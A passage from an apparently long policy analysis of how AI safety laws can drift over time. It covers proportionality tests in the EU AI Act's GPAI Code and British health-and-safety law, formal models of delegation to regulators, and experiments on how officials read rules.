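Recital (i) seems to support the stricter official's reading. It names only the assessment and mitigation of risk as the purpose that should guide interpretation, although the chapter's opening objectives also include promoting the uptake of AI and supporting innovation. But the recital also defers to AI Office guidance, without explaining what to do if the guidance conflicts with that purpose. A later AI Office that cared less about these risks could publish guidance treating whole classes of model as low-risk, and companies that followed it would be reading the chapter as recital (i)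 instructs.

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs explained that they had drafted for only the 5 to 15 or so providers with the most advanced models. They warned that the compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Among other remedies, they proposed that the Commission publish enforcement priorities confining the duties to risks specific to the frontier. Such guidance would lighten the burden on many companies and still match the drafters' intent. But an AI Office that wanted to strip the chapter of most of its effect could do so through the same guidance, by defining the frontier very narrowly.

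The status of the Code is also open to interpretation. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis published while the Code was still in draft, notes that the Commission may give a code "general validity" across the EU, a term the Act does not define. According to the article, this can defensibly be read as making a voluntary code binding on every provider or as having a much narrower effect. The Code's effect on fines is also uncertain. The Commission takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which could reduce the penalty, but according to the article, signatories may also face additional penalties for breaking those commitments.

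### A worked example

Suppose that an evaluation costs €3 million and that the company would fix whatever it found, removing a risk of €10 billion in harm. A lenient official puts the chance of the harm at 1 in 100,000, expects €100,000 of harm, and waives the evaluation. Some years later, a strict official applying the same text puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, expects €10 million of harm, and requires the evaluation. The decision changes at a chance of about 1 in 3,333, where the expected harm equals the cost.

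The lenient official and the strict one may both be conscientious, because nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the result in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", instead of precise figures. A company could reasonably describe both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance as "unlikely", and the record would then not show the hundredfold difference between them.

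Experience would correct these estimates very slowly. Suppose the strict official is right, and the lenient one waives twenty such evaluations of separate risks. The companies save €60 million, while the public bears €200 million of expected harm. Yet there is a 98% chance that no harm occurs, in which case the lenient official will seem to have been sensible. If the lenient official is right, the strict one makes companies spend €60 million to prevent €2 million of expected harm. Probably no harm will occur then either, and the strict official can credit the evaluations.

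### A burden weighted towards safety

British law weights the comparison in favour of safety. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case, concerned the roof and sides of a mine road. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the owner had an absolute duty under the Coal Mines Act 1911 to make them secure, and could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith described the test as weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner would succeed by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

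The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same test under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. HSE describes the test as a bias on the side of safety, because a measure can't be refused just for costing somewhat more than its benefit. HSE has no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives some rules of thumb. Inspectors of nuclear sites start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs three times its benefit. For risks to the public, HSE gives a factor of 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

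The table applies those factors to the €3 million evaluation.

| Cost may exceed benefit by a factor of | Evaluation compulsory if the chance of harm is at least | Lenient official (1 in 100,000) | Strict official (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1 in 3,333 | Waives it | Requires it |
| 2 | 1 in 6,667 | Waives it | Requires it |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | Waives it | Requires it |
| 10 | 1 in 33,333 | Waives it | Requires it |
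| 30 | 1 in 100,000 | Requires it | Requires it |

The lenient official would still waive the evaluation unless the law required it even when its cost was thirty times its benefit, which is three times the highest factor in HSE's guidance. The weighting raises the threshold by a factor of ten at most, while the officials disagree by a factor of a hundred.

Weighting does not really reduce disagreement, either. With a factor of 10, officials who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 would both require the evaluation, whereas without weighting they would disagree. But officials who put it at 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000 would now disagree, whereas without weighting they would both waive it. Weighting does ensure that more of the errors fall on the side of safety.

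A factor that rises with the risk may even widen the gap, because an official who thinks the risk is low will also choose a lower factor. HSE partly guards against this by counting severity as well as probability. It gives extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once, reasoning that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. A €10 billion disaster would presumably get a high factor even if it were very unlikely.

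The British test differs from the European one in two other ways. *Fedesa* requires the authority to choose the least onerous of several suitable measures. HSE expects a company to choose the option that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, and will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. HSE also refuses to consider a company's size or finances, so all companies face the same standard. The Code, by contrast, lets small firms give less detail in their reports on models and put one board member, rather than a committee, in charge of oversight. These concessions mostly concern paperwork, but a sympathetic official could use recital (h) to argue for more.

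HSE staff seldom do this arithmetic. They mostly compare a company's precautions with established good practice, and HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis undermine that practice. Relying on good practice probably does more than any other factor to make inspectors consistent. It helps less with AI, where many safety practices are still immature. HSE also warns that a practice may not be good enough even if everyone in an industry follows it, whereas the Code's glossary defines "best practice" partly by what AI providers accept.

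### Britain's change of course

One criticism of the weighted test is that it makes officials too strict. In nuclear power, it sometimes leads to demands for ever-lower risk, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which examined British nuclear regulation for the government. The law requires risk to be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators had come to stress "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

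Its clearest example is the target radiation dose for people outside a nuclear site, 0.02 millisieverts a year. The nuclear regulator derived it from two figures: an acceptable annual risk of death of one in a million, and a 5% increase in the risk of death per sievert. The second figure is based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, which is uncertain at very low doses. The target is less than a hundredth of the 2.7 millisieverts the average person in Britain receives each year, and a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, so companies' past success led to stricter expectations. The Taskforce also wanted more emphasis on cost and timely delivery, so its verdict was not about safety alone.

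Its remedy is to ask whether a measure is "proportionate" instead of whether its cost is grossly disproportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* notes that this follows a remark in a later case, *Baker v Quantum*, which called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Judges added that test to the duty, and ministers could remove it by secondary legislation, without a new Act of Parliament. In March 2026 the government backed all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, asks how much the changes might reduce regulatory independence. The reformers evidently worry about drift too, since the UK government also plans a panel, chaired by its energy department, to preserve the review's intent as officials carry it out.

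### Why drafters still use them

Despite these problems, an AI safety law would probably work worse without a proportionality clause. Some of its duties would be absurd in particular cases. Schauer observed that officials in American law tend to correct gross mismatches between a rule and a case anyway, and a clause lets officials do so openly. According to HSE, requiring employers to address every workplace hazard formally would be excessively burdensome and largely useless. An AI company that had to run every known test after every small update would face a similar burden, and the law might eventually lose its political support because of the company's complaints.

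These clauses also adapt to new risks and technology without amendment. The phrase "reasonably practicable" applied to mine roofs in 1911 and now applies to nuclear reactors. A precaution that was once too expensive becomes compulsory when technology makes it cheap.

The main argument against proportionality clauses is that they make it hard to detect when officials drift from the law's purpose. An official who announced that catastrophic risks did not matter would obviously be departing from that purpose, but one who estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000 appears to be applying the law. The estimate may reflect the evidence, a lack of interest in the subject, or pressure from ministers, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. Companies also hold most of the information about their models and have a reason to supply low estimates. An official who wants to obstruct the industry could similarly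 disguise that aim by using high estimates.

### Narrowing the range

Drafters can keep the clause and still limit how far officials may take it. Their most powerful choice is probably who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of harm between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A company that must show the chance is below 1 in 3,333 will fail and have to run the evaluation. It will not have to run it if the official must instead show that the chance is above that figure, because the evidence cannot establish that either. *Edwards* put the burden on the mine owner. The Code sets a weaker requirement for AI companies, which must justify their conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable and include a safety margin for uncertainty, but reach that conclusion themselves. Even a real burden of proof will not help much if a later official accepts weak proof.

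The law can also settle whose risk estimate counts. Under the Code, the company makes the first estimate. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants the government, not individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. That would make regulators more consistent, but a new government could change the standard for all of them at once, and officials would still have to estimate whether a given risk exceeded it. An independent panel looks safer for a law that has to outlast several governments. The panel could publish a range of estimates for each kind of risk, and the statute could require officials to use the upper end unless they had evidence against it.

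Finally, the law can require written reasons. The Code already requires them from companies, whose reports must include the conditions under which the case for a model's safety would no longer hold. The chapter does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it accepts a company's case. EU institutions must give reasons for formal legal acts, but a decision not to act against a company may never take that form. A stronger clause would make officials record the chance of harm they assumed, their evidence for it, and the figure at which they would have decided differently. HSE similarly recommends that companies vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. If the lenient official had written "1 in 100,000, and I would require the evaluation above 1 in 3,333", the next official would have had to explain what evidence had raised the estimate a hundredfold.

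## Formal models of when to trust later officials

A legislature that gives later officials discretion benefits from their knowledge but risks that their aims will differ from its own. Political scientists study this trade-off with spatial models, which treat policies as points on a line and give each person a preferred point, or ideal. The models clarify which facts the choice depends on and how much each one matters, but they are not evidence of how real officials behave.

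### The basic comparison

Suppose the line measures how much protection the public has from dangerous AI systems, and the enacting coalition's ideal is 7. The coalition's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 7, so the loss is 1 if the outcome is 6 and 16 if the outcome is 3.

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models the outcome of a law as x = p + ω, where p is the policy legislators choose and ω is a shock that nobody could foresee when the law passed. For example, if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the same compute threshold protects the public less, and the shock is negative. Assume that shocks average zero. Their variance, σ², is then the average of their squares, and it measures how much the legislature failed to foresee.

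The best fixed rule sets p at 7. The outcome is 7 + ω, so the expected loss is σ². An official with discretion sees the shock before acting and cancels it, setting policy at a − ω, where a is the official's own ideal. The outcome is then always a, and the coalition loses (a − 7)², the square of the official's bias. Discretion therefore beats the fixed rule when

(a − 7)² < σ²

or, in words, when the official's squared bias is smaller than the variance of the shock.

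If the variance is 4, as it would be if shocks of +2 and −2 were equally likely, the coalition's average loss under the fixed rule is 4. Its loss under discretion is only 1 with a friendly official whose ideal is 6, but 16 with a hostile one whose ideal is 3. If hostile officials hold office for a share q of the time, the average loss under discretion is 1 + 15q, which is less than 4 only if q is below 20%. A coalition that expects its opponents to govern a third of the time should therefore write the fixed rule, even though later officials will know more and most of them will be friendly.

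Squaring the distance also means that opposite errors do not cancel. An over-strict official with an ideal of 11 also gives the coalition a loss of 16. If lax and over-strict officials alternate, the average outcome is 7, but the coalition still loses 16 every year.

The expected loss from discretion is the square of the officials' average bias plus the variance of their ideals. At the 20% break-even point, the average ideal is 5.4, which gives a squared bias of 2.56, and the variance is 1.44, for a total of 4. Uncertainty about who will hold office thus counts against discretion in the same way that uncertainty about technology counts against a fixed rule.

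### Thirty years of change

The legislature's forecasts should get worse as the law ages. Suppose the variance of the shock starts at zero and grows by 0.5 a year for 30 years. The fixed rule's average loss is then 7.5, and discretion does better if hostile officials hold office less than about 43% of the time. If two parties each govern half the time and one is hostile, the fixed rule still does better.

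The average leaves out a large change over the law's life. For the first two years, the fixed rule does at least as well as a friendly official. The break-even share is 27% by year 10, 60% by year 20 and 93% by year 30. A coalition might therefore want a rule at first and discretion later. Schuett and colleagues recommended the reverse for AI, starting with principles and moving towards rules. Under both approaches, officials should have more discretion when uncertainty is greater. The approaches differ on whether uncertainty will grow as technology moves away from what the drafters knew, or shrink as regulators learn which safety practices work.

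The example also assumes that hostile officials in year 30 are no more hostile than those in year 1. If the variance of officials' ideals also grew by 0.5 a year, the fixed rule would do better even if every official started out friendly. The case for discretion grows stronger over time only if technology becomes unpredictable faster than politics does. For AI, that seems likely over five years but is much less clear over thirty, since few legislators in 1996 could have said what a telecommunications commissioner of 2024 would want.

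Amending the rule would reduce the need for discretion. If the legislature reset it every ten years to reflect new knowledge, the average variance would fall to 2.5 and the break-even share to 10%. But later legislators would be resetting it, and they might not be aiming for 7.

### Protection from politicians and from correction

A coalition that grants discretion has to decide whom the officials should answer to. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) describe an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement, made in advance, that limits what legislators and the president can each do to the agency later. In a commentary on that work the same year, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued that such protection has a drawback, and Shepsle returned to the problem in 1992. Measures that keep an agency responsive to elected politicians limit bureaucratic drift, because the politicians can correct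 an agency that pursues its own aims. They also expose it to coalitional drift, because later politicians may belong to a new coalition. Measures that free the agency from later politicians limit coalitional drift but allow bureaucratic drift, because those politicians can't correct the agency.

The earlier numbers give a rough idea of when protection is worthwhile. A responsive agency adopts the aims of each government, so the coalition's average yearly loss is 1 + 15q, where q is the share of time hostile governments hold office. A protected agency keeps its own ideal whoever governs. If that ideal is 5, the yearly loss is 4, and protection is better when q exceeds 20%. If it is 4, the yearly loss is 9, and protection is better only when q exceeds 53%. The coalition has to choose before it knows where the agency will settle. Its protections would also hinder a friendly government that later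 wanted to move the agency from 4 back to 6.

Legislators can avoid both kinds of drift by leaving officials almost nothing to decide. The political scientist Terry Moe, quoted in Epstein and O'Halloran's *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), wrote that today's authorities can specify an agency's work "in excruciating detail" to leave future authorities little to control. Moe thought this a poor way to create effective organisations, because the authorities knowingly burden agencies with unsuitable structures. In the spatial model, this approach is the fixed rule, which results in a loss of σ² under any government.

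Each of these designs leaves the coalition with a different main risk: bureaucratic drift with a protected agency, coalitional drift with a responsive one, and governance misspecification with a detailed statute. A more protected Federal Communications Commission might have been more consistent on broadband, but it could equally have spent twenty years applying an interpretation that Congress disliked.

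### Limits on discretion

A legislature can choose something between a fixed rule and full discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran start from an agency that can move policy some distance from the original bargain without being reversed, because reversal needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. Congress can set tighter limits in the statute and leave the courts to enforce them. For example, it can let an agency set farm price supports anywhere between 60% and 90% of a benchmark price.

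The table shows how much such limits can reduce the coalition's average loss in the worked example, where shocks of +2 and −2 are equally likely.

| What the official may do | Friendly official (ideal 6) | Lax official (ideal 3) | Over-strict official (ideal 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply policy 7 exactly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose any policy | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Choose any policy from 5 to 9 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
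| Tighten policy above 7 but never loosen it | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |

A range from 5 to 9 is just wide enough for an official to cancel either shock. After a shock of +2, the lax official wants to cut policy to 1 but must stop at 5, which produces the outcome the coalition wanted. After a shock of −2, the official can still produce an outcome of 3. The range therefore halves the damage and raises the share of hostile officials that the coalition can tolerate from 20% to about 47%. It works this well because the coalition knew how large the shocks would be. If the shocks were ±4, the same limits would stop even a friendly official from adjusting far enough, and the loss would be 4.

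The last row of the table is an anti-backsliding clause. It does exactly as well as the fixed rule against a lax official, and it lets a friendly one respond to new dangers, but it does not restrain an over-strict one. A coalition that fears laxity much more than overreach should favor such a clause, so its absence from the EU AI Act's compute threshold is more notable. A coalition that fears both also needs a ceiling on how strict the rule can become.

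Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress's choice between writing detailed laws and delegating with a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Writing the details takes legislators' time and expertise, while delegating reduces their control. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore predict that Congress will delegate more when the subject is complex, when the president's preferences are close to its own, and when the committee that would otherwise write the details is unrepresentative of the chamber. They tested these predictions on 257 important American laws enacted between 1947 and 1992. On average, 28% of a law's major provisions delegated authority to the executive. Adjusting for procedural constraints such as time limits, reporting duties and appeals lowered the average discretion score to 18%.

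*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) found that the amount of discretion bills gave the executive varied widely by subject. Bills from the House armed services committee gave the most, and bills from the committees on taxation, the budget and the House's own affairs gave the least. Tax breaks let legislators reward particular groups, so legislators prefer to write those details themselves. Airline safety is a contrasting example. It needs technical knowledge, brings legislators little credit when nothing goes wrong, and unites Congress and the president, who both want fewer accidents at a tolerable cost. Failures are also easy to see. AI safety is similarly technical and brings little political reward, but governments disagree more about how much safety to require, and a regulator's neglect of the risk of a rare catastrophe might go unnoticed for years.

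Limits in real laws also serve the interests of the legislators who write them. In 1988 Congress wanted to close surplus military bases, but every member wanted to keep the local one. It set up an independent commission to draw up a list, which the defense secretary and then Congress could reject only as a whole. The commission recommended closing 86 bases and shrinking or reorganising 54 others, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to block the list. But the law also required each closure to pay for itself within six years. A Virginia congressman had asked for that condition because the base in his district still contained unexploded Confederate shells, which would have been very expensive to clear, and the base stayed open. The commission served the law's general purpose quite well, but it would have been a mistake to read every limit in the law as an expression of that purpose.

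This theory of delegation has a more serious problem when a law has to last. It predicts that legislators will give more discretion to a president they trust, but that president will leave office within eight years and successors will inherit the discretion. In the worked example, a coalition that considered only the friendly official in office would choose full discretion, which loses 1, over the fixed rule, which loses 4. If legislators do behave as the theory predicts, laws passed under a friendly government may be the least protected against a hostile one.

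### Delegation by a deadlocked legislature

A legislature that cannot agree on how to update a law may still agree to let someone else update it. Callander and Krehbiel show this with a two-period model in which legislators on both the left and the right must consent to any change. In their example, the left legislator's ideal outcome is 0, the right legislator's is 2, and the existing policy produces 1.5. Between the periods, a shock moves the outcome up or down by 0.5.

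If the legislature delegates nothing, the policy stays where it is. After the shock, one side likes the new outcome better and blocks any adjustment. The left-hand legislator therefore loses 1.5² = 2.25 in the first period and an average of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 in the second, for a total of 4.75. An agency with an ideal point of a would cancel the shock, and this legislator would lose 2a² in total, which is less than 4.75 if a is below about 1.54. By the same calculation, the right-hand legislator prefers the agency if a is above about 1.39. Both sides will therefore hand over full control to an agency whose ideal point lies between those two figures, even though they cannot agree on any change to the policy itself.

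The two sides could in principle promise each other to update the law themselves after a shock, but the side that gained from the shock would break the promise. Delegating the adjustment to an agency solves this problem because the supermajority rule that prevents the legislature from updating the law also prevents either side from taking back the agency's power.

Callander and Krehbiel use "drift" to mean a change in outcomes under an unchanged policy. This is closer to governance misspecification than to either kind of drift discussed above. One of their examples is the American tax treatment of "carried interest", which was meant to encourage investment in real estate. The policy did not change, but private equity and venture capital managers came to use it to pay a lower tax rate on their fees.

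Limits on the agency look less attractive in this model than in the table above. Whoever proposes the bill can use them to pull outcomes towards their own ideal, even when the legislature would have accepted an unrestricted agency. The limits then stop the agency from offsetting some shocks, and the resulting fluctuations harm every legislator. Whether a limit protects a law's purpose or merely favours its sponsor depends on how biased the agency would be without it.

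The model keeps everyone's preferences fixed, and the paper lists changing preferences as a subject for later work. The model also leaves out the president, who appoints the agency's leaders. These omissions matter a great deal for a law meant to last decades. In the broadband dispute, the Federal Communications Commission kept its discretion under an unchanged statute, but the aims of the people exercising it changed. The model therefore supports broad delegation mainly where something else, such as protection from dismissal, keeps the agency's preferred policy steady. Such safeguards are again subject to Horn and Shepsle's trade-off.

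### What an overseer can see

Having a second body check the agency's work can also make discretion safer. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) model an overseer, such as a court or the White House office that reviews regulations, that can only block new rules. The agency can improve a rule by putting more work into it, but the overseer sees only part of that work. A court can tell whether the agency followed the required procedures, answered objections and compiled a detailed record. It is worse at judging the agency's scientific analysis, and may never see the informal part of that analysis.

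An agency that must satisfy a demanding overseer puts more effort into work the overseer can see and less into work it can't. The agency works harder in total, so its rule is still better than it would have been without oversight, but dividing the same effort differently would have produced a better one. An AI regulator might write longer justifications and spend less time probing models in ways that leave no record. Sometimes the visible work takes so much effort that the agency drops the rule, even though a better division of effort could have produced one that both the agency and the overseer preferred to no rule.

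Whether oversight benefits society depends on what is wrong with the agency. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson distinguish drift, where the agency's aims differ from society's, from slack, where it does too little work. If the only problem is slack, society gains from an overseer that is more sceptical of regulation than society is, as long as the overseer's demands don't make the agency give up.

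The result reverses if the agency is diligent but wants more regulation than society does. Suppose society and the overseer both value the existing situation at 10. The agency does just enough work to produce a rule that the overseer also values at 10, and this work uses resources worth 2 that could have gone elsewhere. The overseer ignores that cost and approves the rule, which leaves society with 8. Here oversight helps only when it prevents the rule, and society would do at least as well by either leaving the agency alone or banning the regulation.

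Agencies in this model benefit from letting the overseer see more, because they then waste less effort proving a rule's quality. The paper therefore favours training overseers and making disclosure easier over forcing agencies to disclose. That advice assumes that the agency and the overseer share basic values and differ only on how to balance them. The model does not cover a later official who wants a safety law to fail, and who would have good reason to hide neglect.

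An overseer that can only block rules can also do little about inaction, so it protects companies from zealous officials much better than it protects the public when officials fail to act. The European Parliament and Council's power to object to a new compute threshold has this weakness. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson note that lawsuits to force an American agency to regulate rarely succeed, and that the agency keeps a great deal of discretion even when it loses.

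### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The basic comparison requires the coalition to know roughly what later officials will want. With a variance of 4, it should grant discretion if hostile officials will hold office 15% of the time and refuse if the figure is 25%. Nobody can forecast governments twenty years ahead that accurately. Limiting discretion to the range from 5 to 9 requires a less accurate forecast, because it beats the fixed rule at either figure. The case for bounded discretion is therefore stronger than the case for a fixed rule or unlimited discretion, provided the drafters have a reasonable idea of how large the shocks could be.

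These models also assume that officials are competent. Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, drop this assumption and let the result of an official's action miss its target by a random amount. The variance of these errors adds to everyone's loss. If a friendly official at 6 misjudged the shock with an error variance of 3, the loss from discretion would be 1 + 3 = 4, no better than under the fixed rule. Incompetence also makes statutory limits less effective. Officials who may break a limit by accident, however hard they try to comply, have less reason to try, so legislators have to allow them more room than they would like. Limits therefore work worst in the least competent agencies, which may be where a coalition most wants them.

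When policies differ on more than one dimension, the coalition may have no ideal point. Suppose three equal groups of legislators are choosing between compulsory testing, licensing and no law. The first group ranks testing first, then licensing, then no law. The second ranks licensing first, then no law, then testing. The third ranks no law first, then testing, then licensing. Two of the three groups prefer testing to licensing, two prefer licensing to no law, and two prefer no law to testing. Whatever passes, a majority would have preferred something else. Jorgensen and Shepsle, in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, have such cycles in mind when they describe Congress as "a body with no head and 535 bellies". If the coalition has no ideal point, nobody can calculate an official's distance from it, so the formula for choosing between rules and discretion no longer applies. One can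 still ask whether the official kept to the terms of the bargain.

The squared loss penalizes laxity and overreach equally, but legislators who pass a safety law may fear laxity more. If losses from outcomes below 7 are doubled, the loss is 6 under the fixed rule at 7, 2 under a friendly official and 32 under a lax one. The break-even share of lax officials falls from 20% to about 13%. Coalitions that worry most about catastrophe should therefore be slower to trust later officials than the basic model suggests, unless they expect those officials to be too strict.

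Shocks may not average zero either. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* begins by observing that populations grow, new technologies appear and social norms evolve. Some of this change is in a predictable direction. If protection under a fixed policy slid by 0.1 a year, the slide would add an average of 3 to the fixed rule's loss over thirty years. But legislators who foresaw the slide could cancel it by writing a schedule into the statute, as they might for the falling cost of computation. Only change they cannot foresee is a reason for discretion.

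The basic model also assumes that hostile officials obey a fixed rule. If they could ignore it and produce an outcome of 3 anyway, the loss under a hostile official would be 16 with either the rule or discretion. Under a friendly official, the loss would be 4 with the rule and 1 with discretion, so the rule would no longer have any advantage. Officials in Huber and McCarty's model also weigh the penalty for breaking the law against the chance of being caught. The fixed compute thresholds in the American state laws therefore protect against a hostile attorney general only if somebody can make that official enforce them.

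## Experiments on reading and applying rules

Officials must work out what a law requires before they decide how far to follow it, and honest officials can disagree about what it requires. The spatial models leave out this step by assuming that officials already know. To study the problem, some researchers give volunteers short invented cases and ask whether anyone broke the rule. Others change how working inspectors or auditors do their jobs and measure the effect on enforcement.

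### Text against purpose

Hart and Fuller disagreed about whether a rule's words alone can settle a case. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) treated their positions as predictions about how people read rules and tested them in four studies.

In the first experiment, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking, because he wanted to spare his customers the nuisance. Each volunteer then judged four of eight incidents. Almost all (96%) said that a misbehaved dog broke the rule, and 90% said the same of a dog so quiet that people mistook it for a toy. Only 27% said so of a robot dog, although participants thought it bothered customers nearly as much as the misbehaved dog did. For a guide dog the figure was 48%, so two participants picked at random would have agreed about that case only half the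 time.

The second study used 200 volunteers and four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park. The researchers varied whether an action broke the rule's text and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. The table illustrates the four combinations with a "no shoes" rule meant to keep a floor clean, but the percentages cover all four rules.

| Example | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose | Chance that a participant saw a violation |
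|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Brand-new shoes | Yes | No | 62% |
| Muddy bare feet | No | Yes | 22% |
| Clean bare feet | No | No | 4% |

Both a rule's text and its purpose affected how participants read it, but the text mattered more. Officials who read rules this way would often enforce them in harmless cases, and would usually allow harmful conduct that the wording didn't cover, such as training a dangerous model with slightly less computation than the legal threshold.

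The vehicles rule was the one exception to the pattern. The harmless "vehicle" was a toy car, and most participants seem to have thought that a toy car is not a vehicle, so the case did not test what the researchers intended. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes a method that could catch this problem. Participants see two objects at a time and choose the better example of a vehicle, and their choices are used to give every object a score.

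Whether text outweighed purpose also depended on how the researchers asked the question. In the third study, 175 volunteers judged borderline cases, and each person answered only one kind of question. In one case, the law banned sending text messages while driving, and a driver dictated a message to his phone and then injured several people. Across the 24 cases, judgements that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with moral blame (0.61) as with a breach of the text (0.55).

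In the fourth study, 364 volunteers judged clear-cut cases, and the researchers asked some of them to judge separately whether the person deserved blame. Participants who were not asked about blame rated harmless breaches of the text at 3.46 on a seven-point scale of rule violation and harmful conduct outside the text at 3.54, so they gave the text no more weight than harm. Those who were asked gave ratings of 4.58 and 3.45. The blame question made people stricter about harmless breaches but hardly changed their ratings of harmful conduct outside the text.

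Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. People's idea of a rule may include both its text and its purpose, or it may be purely textual, with moral feelings interfering until people can express them elsewhere. In either case, small procedural details could affect how officials read a law. For example, an enforcement form with separate boxes for "harm caused" and "rule broken" might lead them to read it more literally, but this is a guess. Among participants with legal training, the effect of the blame question was in the same direction but too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

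The cases were invented, and nobody's job or safety depended on the answers. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and did not check that the breaches of text were as serious as the breaches of purpose, so other examples might have produced a smaller gap than the one between 62% and 22%. They also told participants the rule's purpose, whereas an official applying an AI law may have to choose between several, which should make following the text even more attractive.

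### Agreeing with people one never meets

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, studied the question in 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across all their studies. People again tended to follow the letter over the spirit. How strongly they did so varied markedly between countries, because moral judgements influenced people's reading of rules more in some than in others. If officials share these habits, authorities in different countries could apply the same text quite differently without intending to depart from it.

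Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople and more inclined to disregard their own moral view of the act. Earlier evidence for this difference is weaker. In the second study by Struchiner and colleagues, the 98 participants with legal training judged that 58% of harmless breaches of the text violated the rule, compared with 25% of harmful acts that the text did not cover. This gap was slightly narrower than in the whole sample. But 60 of the 98 were still students, so textualism may develop with legal practice.

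The researchers then tested whether a need to coordinate could explain textualism. Pairs of participants played a game that rewarded them for reaching the same answer without communicating. The reward made them follow the literal meaning more closely. People who disagree about morality can still each guess that the other will notice the literal meaning. Hannikainen and colleagues call this meaning a focal point, an answer on which people can converge without discussing it.

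Officials often face a similar problem. An inspector wants to decide as a colleague in another office would, because companies complain about unequal treatment. She also wants a decision that a judge will uphold, and perhaps one that her successor will not reverse. She may never meet any of these people, but they all have the text of the rule, so following it is her safest choice, even if she thinks a different decision would better serve the rule's purpose and suspects that they think so too.

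This pressure to agree has mixed effects on a law that has to last. It restrains both bureaucratic and coalitional drift, because an official with unusual aims will find it harder to win support for a strained reading. But it makes governance misspecification worse, because officials can keep agreeing on a compute threshold long after it has stopped tracking danger. It should also draw them towards the parts of a law that are easiest to agree on. Officials who care mostly about consistency may therefore enforce numerical thresholds, such as "more than 10^26 operations", and neglect standards such as "adequate" cybersecurity, which are much harder to agree on.

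Drafters could supply other focal points. HSE's inspectors already coordinate on established good practice, and published decisions with reasons might help a new regulator's officials do the same. The players in the game had no such record, but officials in 2045 will be able to read what their predecessors decided in 2030. They could therefore also converge on an old interpretation of a rule's purpose, if someone recorded it.

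### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Field experiments can show what officials do at work, which surveys cannot. The best known come from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India with strict pollution standards and high pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary with the same title from J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but it had to assign the extra inspections at random.

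Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues explained that the extra visits brought plants up to the minimum number of inspections the rules prescribed. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the standard.

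Normal inspections had concentrated on the plants that the regulator expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received less than one. In the 2014 version, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group, because a random visit was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

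Text and purpose therefore conflicted inside the agency too. The regulator had been breaking the rule on minimum inspections, but doing so seems to have served the purpose of cutting pollution rather well. A legislature that looked only at the number of visits would have concluded that the officials were neglecting their duty.

To estimate the value of this discretion, Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the regulator's and the plants' behaviour to the experimental data. In their simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. They did not observe that ratio directly, and it depends on the model being roughly right. They also found that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

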